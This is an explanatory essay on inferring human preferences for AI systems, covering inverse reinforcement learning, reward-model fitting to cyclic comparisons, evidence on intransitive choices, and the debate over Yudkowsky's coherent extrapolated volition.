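### Inferring a reward from behaviour

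Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a description of the situations someone can be in, the actions they can take, and where each action is likely to lead. The system then searches for a reward function that explains the person's policy, which is what they do in each situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write that the first methods looked for the reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. For example, if a man walks past two bakeries every morning to buy bread at a third, the system infers that he likes the third shop's bread enough to make up for the longer walk.

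People make mistakes, so most later methods assume that the person is noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta u(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta u(b))},$$

where $u(a)$ is the option's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what has the higher utility. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the best option. If the third bakery is worth 1 to the man, the nearest is worth 0 and $\beta = 2$, he goes to the third with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. Dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives

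$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\bigl(u(a)-u(b)\bigr),$$

so the odds of choosing one option over another show how much more the person values it.

This model treats every departure from the best option as a random slip, but many human errors are systematic. If the man walks to the third shop only because he wrongly believes the nearest one has closed, the model treats each trip as further evidence that he prefers the third shop's bread.

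A worse problem is that $\beta$ and $u$ appear in the formula only as a product. Suppose the third bakery is worth $-1$ to the man, the nearest is still worth 0, and $\beta = -2$. Then $\beta u$ for the third bakery is again 2, and he goes there with the same probability of 88%. So he could like the bread and usually pick what he likes, or dislike it and usually pick what he dislikes. Both descriptions predict the same choices from every possible set of shops, so watching him for longer would not show which is right. If he does like the bread, an AI that acted on the second description would send him to the bakery he likes least.

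### Behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem extends beyond this formula. They divide behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule for turning a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. A father who loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday may want to win but play badly, may want to lose and be good at losing, or may not care and move his pieces out of habit. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly how he would play in every position, so more data on his play would not resolve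 the ambiguity. Using an earlier result, they add that whatever an AI does on his behalf, there is some reward function by which it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. That does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and consider three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

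- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is $-1$ for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that outputs the simplest planner-reward pair that fits needs only a few extra lines of code to run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so each of them is almost as simple as the simplest pair. Similarly, two minus signs turn any sensible pair into one with the opposite reward, adding almost nothing to the program's length.

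These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design one in which the sensible explanation of a person has a one-character name, so the theorem applies only to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A complete explanation would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for wine, and why it has a larger effect for chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, such as those between Allais's lotteries. The conjecture is plausible, but the minus signs are a problem even without it, because a learner cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether someone loves a thing or hates it.

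People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a value learner needs some too, because it can't learn them from observation alone.

### Is it circular to assume that people are rational?

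The obvious normative assumption, that people are rational or at least that $\beta$ is positive, achieves little by itself. The second absurd pair satisfies it by describing a perfectly rational person who is rewarded for doing exactly what they do. Even the coffee drinker who pays three cents to get her own cup back is behaving optimally if she is rewarded for making those particular trades. As in Grace's objection to money pumps, any behaviour is consistent if the outcomes are described finely enough. A designer therefore also has to restrict what the reward can depend on, for instance to the sugar in the cup and the money in the drinker's purse. With that restriction, no utility function fits all three of her choices, so the noisy model has to attribute at least one of them to chance.

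This is not circular as a stipulation. A designer can choose to interpret the man's walks as attempts to get bread he likes, and can defend that interpretation by asking him. The reasoning becomes circular if the designer later cites the fitted utilities as evidence that people have consistent preferences, or tells the coffee drinker that one of her three choices was a slip because it didn't fit, when she might stand by all of them.

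Data could also show that the stipulation is partly wrong. Under the noisy model, if the log-odds of $A$ over $B$ and of $B$ over $C$ are both 1, then those of $A$ over $C$ must be 2. Someone's choices can refute that prediction, but not the assumption that $\beta$ is positive.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

Developers of language models usually learn from people by comparison. They show someone two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. Then they fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The standard assumption behind the fit is the Bradley-Terry model:

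$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

This is the noisily rational model for two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the scores $r$. If two answers have the same score, the model predicts an even split. If one scores 1 higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred.

Suppose the three voters whose two-to-one majorities form a cycle each judge all three pairs, giving nine judgments. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make these judgments most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the condition that the best scores must meet, which is that each option's predicted rate of winning, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual rate. $A$ takes part in six judgments and wins three, so

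$$3\,P(A \succ B) + 3\,P(A \succ C) = 3,$$

and the same holds for $B$ and $C$. Three equal scores satisfy all of these equations, since every probability is then one half. No other scores do, apart from adding the same constant to all three. The fitted model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although every actual majority was two to one. If the voters had been indifferent and tossed coins, the fit would have tended towards the same scores.

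By the general test in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), scores can reproduce the observed rates exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For the three voters, each step of the cycle contributes $\ln 2$, so the sum is $3\ln 2$, or about 2.08.

A definite ranking can also hide the cycle. Suppose two voters rank the options $A$, $B$, $C$, two rank them $B$, $C$, $A$, and one ranks them $C$, $A$, $B$. Majorities prefer $A$ to $B$ by three to two, $B$ to $C$ by four to one, and $C$ to $A$ by three to two. Each option appears in ten judgments, of which $B$ wins six, $A$ five and $C$ four. When every pair gets the same number of judgments, the fitted scores rank options by their average win rates, which Halpern and colleagues connect to a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking here is therefore $B$, $A$, $C$. Two of the three majorities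 disagree with it, and nobody could tell from the scores that there had been a cycle.

Consistent output from the learning model is therefore no evidence that the human preferences it learned from were consistent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that this is still true when answers are scored on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, if developers combine the scores into one number before choosing between answers.

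Data preparation can remove cycles before the model is fitted. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which covers the training of a family of reward models, describes a pipeline that corrects labels or gives them less weight when they form cycles that contradict a model aligned with human-verified judgments. That is sensible if an annotator was careless, but anyone who looked for cycles in the cleaned data would underestimate how many were in people's original labels.

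### Preference purification

Economists have a similar dispute. Behavioural economists found that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as how a cafeteria arranges its food, and some of them tried to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification". They argued that it treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent, and economists assume its consistency and then treat any departure as an error.

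Suppose Joe takes cake when a cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made this kind of example famous, suggest judging a choice by what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and his co-authors reply that these conditions need not determine what Joe wants. He knows what cake and fruit taste like, and finding the nearer one more tempting is not a mistake in reasoning. A perfect reasoner with Joe's feelings might therefore keep switching, in which case anyone who insists that Joe has one true preference has to invent it.

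The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's choices for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. He is surely right when the mistake is factual. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. We can discard that choice as evidence of what the visitors wanted because we know what they failed to see, and we don't have to assume that the rest of their preferences are consistent.

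In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel had also proposed a way to judge people's welfare directly from their choices. On their account, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. Joe sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so neither is unambiguously better for him.

This relation can't contain a cycle. If $A$ were unambiguously better than $B$, $B$ than $C$, and $C$ than $A$, then someone offered all three could not choose any of them, but people do choose something. Suppose the coffee drinker, who picks $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$ in pairs, takes $A$ when she sees all three cups. Then $A$ remains unambiguously better than $B$, and $B$ than $C$. But she has taken $A$ with $C$ available, so $C$ is no longer unambiguously better than $A$. $A$ is not unambiguously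 better than $C$ either, since she takes $C$ when those are the only two.

The definition rules out a cycle, so the absence of one is not evidence of whether her tastes are consistent. But Bernheim and Rangel avoid the cycle by leaving $A$ and $C$ unranked, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit avoids it by adding a ranking that she never gave. Their method would lose this advantage if an analyst discarded choices merely because they conflict with other choices. Joe's choice of cake, for example, would then count as a "mistake" only because he sometimes chooses fruit.

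### Do individual people's choices form cycles?

If people almost never had cyclic preferences, the assumptions built into these models would be harmless. The best-known evidence that some people do comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, arranged so that the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
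|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| $b$ | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| $c$ | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| $d$ | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| $e$ | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize, preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and so on, but to prefer $e$ to $a$ because they would notice the difference in chances. The coffee drinker's preferences have the same structure, because differences too small for her to taste add up to one she can taste. From 18 students he selected eight whose choices in a preliminary session suggested this pattern, and had them make each choice 20 times. Several usually chose the larger prize between neighbours and the better chance between the extremes.

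Because of the selection, the experiment can't show how common cycles are. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised the deeper objection that a person can violate Tversky's criterion without ever having a cyclic preference. The criterion was weak stochastic transitivity, under which someone who chooses $A$ over $B$ at least half the time, and $B$ over $C$ at least half the time, must choose $A$ over $C$ at least half the time. Suppose someone wakes up each day with the ranking of one of the three voters, each equally often. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over many days she chooses $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$, and $C$ over $A$ two thirds of the time each.

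Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore tested whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. Every strict ranking of three options satisfies either one or two of the relations $A \succ B$, $B \succ C$ and $C \succ A$, never none and never all three. For any mixture of rankings, then,

$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

For the person with three rankings, the probabilities of the three choices add up to 2. If she had made each choice 75% of the time, they would add up to 2.25, which is more than any mixture of rankings could produce. "Transitivity of Preferences" (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that the data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

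This weakens the evidence for cycles, but passing the test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy the inequality, so many people with real cycles could pass. Even if Regenwetter and his co-authors are right about everyone, that would not make the noisily rational model correct, because it assumes one fixed utility function and random errors. A person whose ranking changes from day to day, like the woman who ranks her children first on Sunday and the promotion first on Monday, has several sets of preferences, and an AI acting for her has to decide which to serve. Her rankings may each be transitive, but combining them raises the same problems as combining the preferences of different people.

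### Cycles in the data that train language models

Comparisons of language models' answers are poorly suited to detecting cycles in one person's preferences, because different people usually judge different pairs. In the three-voter example, everyone has transitive preferences and each majority is two to one. The win rates would be the same if everyone's preferences were circular, with two thirds of people preferring $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and the rest preferring the reverse in each case. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

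Judgments are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one response much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. Noise alone could produce cycles in a test. Suppose that people rank all responses consistently but pick the one they favour only 80% of the time. They would then agree with themselves on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of repeats. If they judged all three pairs among three responses once each, 16% of the results would be cycles.

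*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested human judgments for consistency more directly. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs, and two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the two judgments conflicted for 14.5% of pairs. When one model had written all six, they conflicted for 33.2%. Feng and colleagues also calculated how many of the 30 judgments per question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking with ties allowed. The average was 2.2 for answers from models of very different ability and 6.5 for answers from a single model.

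Most of these changes come from conflicting pairs rather than intransitivity. Each conflicting pair requires at least one change by itself, which accounts for about 2.2 changes per question in the easier set and 5.0 in the harder one. That leaves almost none in the easier set and about 1.5 per question in the harder one. Because different students judged the same question, even the remaining changes may reflect disagreement between people with consistent preferences.

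The largest data set comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question of two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Xing found that the votes contain a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would explain, so no single score per model can reproduce them. The majorities can still rank the models consistently. Suppose $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$, and $A$ beats $C$, each 60% of the time. The majorities rank the models $A$, $B$, $C$, but the Bradley-Terry model would require $A$ to beat $C$ about 69% of the time, so the log-odds from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$ don't sum to zero. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) likewise states that such a component makes intransitivity likely but does not guarantee it.

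Xing suggests that the cause is limited attention. Voters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one has a flaw that few voters notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. If attention varies enough between pairs, the fitted model can rank the worse of two answers higher even though the majority preferred the better answer in every pair. Preferences that look inconsistent in the aggregate may then be consistent but hard to observe.

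Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found instead that voters separate closely related language models more sharply than the scores predict. They analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Llama 3 70B, for instance, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the score gap implied. Bakshi and colleagues note that limited attention predicts the opposite, since near-copies should be harder to tell apart. They also tried more flexible statistical models that allow cycles. On votes held out from the fit, these reduced the prediction error by at most 0.0002 per vote, out of about 1.05, and they did worse than plain scores on pairs of language models missing from the fitting data.

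Majority cycles do occur in Arena data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that results among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy violate weak stochastic transitivity, although one model in the same data still beat every other head to head. Even ten models form 120 groups of three, so an isolated cycle could easily be chance. The Arena evidence therefore suggests that one score per model leaves out something real, but that cycles among models are not a large part of what is missing.

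Neither conclusion applies directly to reward models, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge, because an Arena score averages over many prompts while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. The conclusions also don't show whether individuals have cyclic preferences among answers. To find out, researchers would need the same people to judge every pair in a set of answers several times. In 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* noted that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

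### Learning from people who are not rational

One response to these problems is to assume less about the person. Edward Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* proves a theorem that derives utilities from the preferences of people who fail to see what their own beliefs imply, whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, and who maximise expected utility only in a limited class of gambles. His axioms apply to only some of a person's preferences.

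The approach goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s showed how to measure utilities with even bets. Suppose a woman regards some event as exactly as likely as not and doesn't care about it for its own sake. She is indifferent between a bet that gives her $A$ if it happens and $D$ if it doesn't, and a bet that gives her $B$ if it happens and $C$ if it doesn't. If she values these bets by their expected utility, then

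$$\tfrac12 u(A) + \tfrac12 u(D) = \tfrac12 u(B) + \tfrac12 u(C),$$

so $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$. She likes $A$ more than $B$ by exactly as much as she likes $C$ more than $D$. Enough comparisons like this one fix her whole scale of utility up to its zero point and unit, and they require her to be orderly only about even bets. She can be as inconsistent as she likes about Allais's lotteries.

This is a much weaker assumption than full rationality, but it still requires some preferences to be consistent. Elliott thinks someone could prefer $P$ to $Q$, $Q$ to $R$ and $R$ to $P$, and that such a person might have no overall utilities for the three. So there may be no utility function for the coffee drinker's three cups. A learning system could reach that conclusion only if its designers allowed for it.

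Another approach infers people's biases along with their goals. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman considered someone who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A model that assumes rational planning infers that they wanted doughnuts from the start, but that doesn't explain why they walked past the turning to a nearer branch of the same shop. Evans and his co-authors gave their system a second hypothesis, that people overvalue immediate pleasures and fail to foresee that they will. The system then calculated the probability of each combination of goal and bias, given the route. It can now treat the route as evidence of temptation, and may infer that the person prefers the café overall.

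Such a system can detect only the biases its designers thought of, and it relies on their judgment that these are biases. It doesn't conclude that the person hates both places and reliably seeks out the worst, but only because nobody included that possibility. Leaving it out is reasonable, but doing so is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

A system might also allow for more than one set of goals. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, which its method is designed to recover separately. Applying the method to people would preserve information that a single score loses, but someone would still have to decide how much each ranking counted.

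Armstrong and Mindermann also mention attempts to learn the planner, either by assuming that it is close to noisily rational or by training on tasks where the reward is already known. A friend of the chess-playing father could use the second method. If the father enters a tournament and says that he is trying to win, his games there show how well he plays when he wants to. If he beats strong opponents on Saturday and loses to his daughter on Sunday, he is probably letting her win. This inference depends on believing what he said about the tournament, because his moves alone could not show that he was trying to win.

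## Why should an AI act only where people's idealised wishes agree?

A person can sincerely ask for something that won't get him what he wants. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, which he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

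Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out the idealised preferences of everyone alive and act on them where they agree. "Coherent" here refers to this agreement.

### The definition

The AI is to estimate what people would wish for if several things were true of them:

- They knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- They thought faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
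- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing and hopes to outgrow. If he did outgrow it, the plan would horrify him, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- They had grown up farther together. People form their views in company, so the AI should model how they would influence one another.

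Other clauses of the definition limit what the AI may do with the results. It should act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't yet made and the AI can't predict. The definition also requires the AI to extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they would want it to, so their wishes govern the method too.

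Yudkowsky describes a volition by its spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow and the AI cannot find out more. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, someone might not want the banana if he gets it but complain if he doesn't. The coffee drinker's circular tastes would presumably count as muddle too, so the term covers inconsistency along with other kinds of conflict.

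Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. A medium-distance volition would take extended education and argument to explain, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

He then defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions have little muddle or spread on the matter in question and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they care more or have a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less.

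This differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He gives no formula. If we ignored muddle and multiplied the number of people by how much each cared, the two groups would balance if each person in the 10% cared six times as much as each person in the 60%. But we can't compare how much different people care from their preferences alone, as the example of the two travellers showed.

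Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which presents Yudkowsky's later view, points to a possible way round this problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested settling conflicts between ethical theories with an imaginary parliament, in which each theory has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions most important to that theory. If people had equal shares of influence, vegans could use theirs to protect animals and prevail over a majority that cared little either way, without anyone having to measure how strongly vegans feel.

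The outcome of such bargaining depends on what happens if it fails. Thomas Cederborg noticed that in Bostrom's original version, failure would give each participant a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that the others regard it as 100 times as bad as the future they want is good. If that good future is worth 1, their expected value from the lottery is

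$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01.$$

The other 99% would do better with a future worth nothing to them than with a random dictatorship, so the 1% could demand all the resources in exchange for not creating a hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to bargain from a random dictatorship. Giving weight to strong minorities protects people only if the starting point of the bargaining doesn't reward threats.

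### Blocking and steering

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal requires less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. As distance and spread increase, a "yes" should weaken much faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

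The rule is plausible because people who want different things may still agree about which outcomes to avoid. Arbital gives the example of an AI that turns everyone into paperclips. Nearly everyone would object to this on reflection, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings, so a friendly AI should prevent it but not choose people's toppings for them.

Deciding which actions count as blocking is harder. If most villagers want a dam to stop the yearly floods and a few object, the objectors are blocking the dam, but the majority could equally say it wants to block the floods. Yudkowsky distinguishes blocking an outcome from bringing one about by how narrow a range of futures the AI would rule out or select. This test requires a way to measure ranges of futures, which he does not provide. If the AI treats whatever would happen without it as the default, the rule favours people who are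 content with the way things are.

Yudkowsky demoted these rules within two days of writing them. He decided he had confused a good world to live in with an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want. If replacing the first procedure also required broad agreement, humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. The rules about influence might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they didn't make it too hard to change.

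He later clarified the name as well. Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him explaining that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition is necessarily coherent. So the definition doesn't predict that people would agree, but whether the AI would have much to do depends on whether they would. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry lists the possibility that human values won't converge among the proposal's main problems.

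### Reasons for waiting until people agree

One motive for the proposal is humility, since designers who write their values into a machine also write in their mistakes. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. If their AI had instead worked out what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments, it might have corrected this mistake.

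This is a reason to extrapolate people's wishes, but not to require that those wishes agree. An AI that extrapolated the wishes of one thoughtful Greek might also have corrected the error. Arbital considers an argument for extrapolating only the wishes of people who contribute to the project. If including everyone is right, the contributors would realise this on reflection, and an AI following their extrapolated wishes would then include everyone. So a designer who is humble about her present opinions may still trust what she would think after reflection, and she needs another reason to consult the rest of humanity.

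One reason is fairness. Yudkowsky says that the programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else and describes the proposal as his attempt "not to be a jerk". But fairness doesn't require agreement. In one of Arbital's examples, two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, the helper should find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide who wins. The coin toss gives both people the same chance, so it's a fair way to decide when they disagree.

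Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. This requires them to accept a procedure before they know what it will choose, which they might do even if their volitions conflict. Arbital argues that extrapolating every living person is the obvious arrangement to settle on. A commenter there disagrees. Some people might give weight to everyone who has ever lived, others to future generations, and the rich might prefer weights that reflect current influence. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which could give powerful people a reason to fight.

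Keeping the peace and being fair can also favour different answers about whose wishes to count. One of Arbital's reasons for excluding other mammals is that they can't get angry and withdraw their support. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't do so either, but Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind. Vegans could reasonably ask why the same consideration doesn't apply to cows. Arbital's answer is that vegans can use their own share of influence to protect cows.

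Caution supports a veto. An AI powerful enough to reshape the world might do something irreversible to fulfil a wish that most people would reject, so it should hold back when there is serious opposition. But that doesn't mean it needs humanity's agreement for everything it does. If a woman asks it to treat her headache, her consent and the absence of harm to others seem sufficient. A cautious design must also specify what happens when someone uses the veto. Doing nothing is not always the cautious choice, since the villagers who wait for unanimity about the dam will be flooded again next year.

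Yudkowsky also argues that collective decisions are easier to undo. An AI that granted each individual's wish would have to start with fixed rules about who counts as an individual and how people may affect one another, and no individual's wish could change those rules. People who decided together could adopt individual rights later. This is a good reason to let humanity revise the rules, but a majority vote would allow that too.

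Agreement doesn't guarantee safety, either. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of humanity would agree on reflection to exclude the other 20%, or to let people create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility" and refuses to rule it out in advance, because he would expect to get several items wrong in any list of rights he wrote himself. He suggests instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and say yes or no.

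Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition, then checks whether the project's contributors, as extrapolated, would accept the result. If they wouldn't, it repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This may well be safer, but only because a small group can veto what everyone else agrees on.

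### Is agreement evidence of being right?

Agreement can also seem valuable because people who reach the same answer are more likely to be right. This reason does depend on agreement, and a calculation shows when it works. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely before anyone is asked. Each judge has a 0.4 chance of being right, and a judge who errs is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong answers.

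Now suppose that two judges work independently and give the same answer. The chance that both are right is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Each wrong answer has a chance of $0.6/9 = 1/15$ from each judge, so the chance that both choose the same wrong answer is $9 \times (1/15)^2 = 0.04$. Given that they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.04} = 0.8.$$

Their agreement doubles the probability because two mistaken judges would usually have made different mistakes. Changing the assumptions can remove the benefit:

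| What the observer knows | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| One judge gave it | 0.40 |
| Two independent judges gave it | 0.80 |
| Two judges gave it, one copying the other | 0.40 |
| Two judges gave it, with an even chance that one copied | 0.47 |
| Two judges gave it, and all mistaken judges choose the same wrong answer | 0.31 |
| Two independent judges gave it, each right only 0.1 of the time | 0.10 |

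In the fourth case, the judges agree with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, and agree on the right answer with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.28$. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability $0.28/0.6 \approx 0.47$, so an even chance of copying removes most of the benefit of agreement. In the fifth case, the judges don't consult each other, but everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer. Both are right with probability 0.16 and both are wrong with probability 0.36, so an answer they agree on is less likely to be right than a single judge's answer. The judges in the last row perform at chance level, so their agreement leaves the initial probability of one in ten unchanged.

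Extrapolated volitions are far from independent because a single AI would calculate all of them. An error in its model of human reasoning might push billions of simulated people towards the same conclusion. If it found an argument that persuaded nearly everyone for bad reasons, the result would look like overwhelming agreement. Simulating people as having grown up farther together makes the extrapolation more realistic, but it also makes their answers depend on one another. An AI could test for this by extrapolating separate groups with different methods, as scientists repeat an experiment in different laboratories.

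The calculation also assumes that one of the ten answers is right, whatever the judges think. Arbital compares the proposal to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both accept the answer of an AI that reasoned well from the evidence. The electron has a mass whether or not they agree on it, but it is much less clear that there is a fact about how to weigh liberty against happiness. Arbital also expresses doubt that all humans embody the same implicit moral questions.

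Agreement plays a different role in ideal-adviser theories, which hold that moral facts consist in what suitably idealised people would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, points out that on such a theory the advisers can't be collectively mistaken, because their preferences make things right or wrong. He uses the same reason to defend giving each adviser equal weight. If their preferences were only evidence of some independent moral fact, some advisers might have more expertise and deserve more weight.

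A defender of acting on agreement therefore has to say whether agreement makes something right or is only evidence that it is right. If agreement makes it right, the advisers have no independent answer to get wrong, so the calculation doesn't apply. If agreement is only evidence, the calculation applies, but equal weights need a separate defence, such as fairness. Yudkowsky relies on neither claim. He says coherent extrapolated volition would have no moral authority and wouldn't oblige him to change his own opinions if it differed from them.

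### Would people agree after reflection?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some convergence. People disagree partly because they hold different factual beliefs, have reasoned badly, or have impulses they wish were weaker, and extrapolation would reduce all of these. Hatred also tends to cancel out when two peoples each want to harm the other, while the goodwill of Gandhi and Martin Luther King towards everyone adds up.

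This may be true of hatred, but two people who wish everyone well and have their facts right can still disagree about how to help. One might think that a government should make its people as happy as possible, and the other that it should leave them free to choose badly.

The philosopher Michael Smith claimed that the desires of fully rational people converge "by definition", because a desire is rationally justified only if others could also see the justification. Adler replies that this depends on what counts as a justification. Suppose one person prefers Renaissance to modern painting because it fits values he has held since childhood, and another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can know everything about the other, understand his reason, and still keep his own preference.

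The same thing can happen with impartial moral preferences. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes for the sake of equality, even if they substantially reduce overall well-being. She does so because equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. Someone from another family could be just as impartial and disagree with her. Stipulating that neither is rational until they agree would make their convergence a consequence of how one uses the word "rational", not evidence about what informed people would want.

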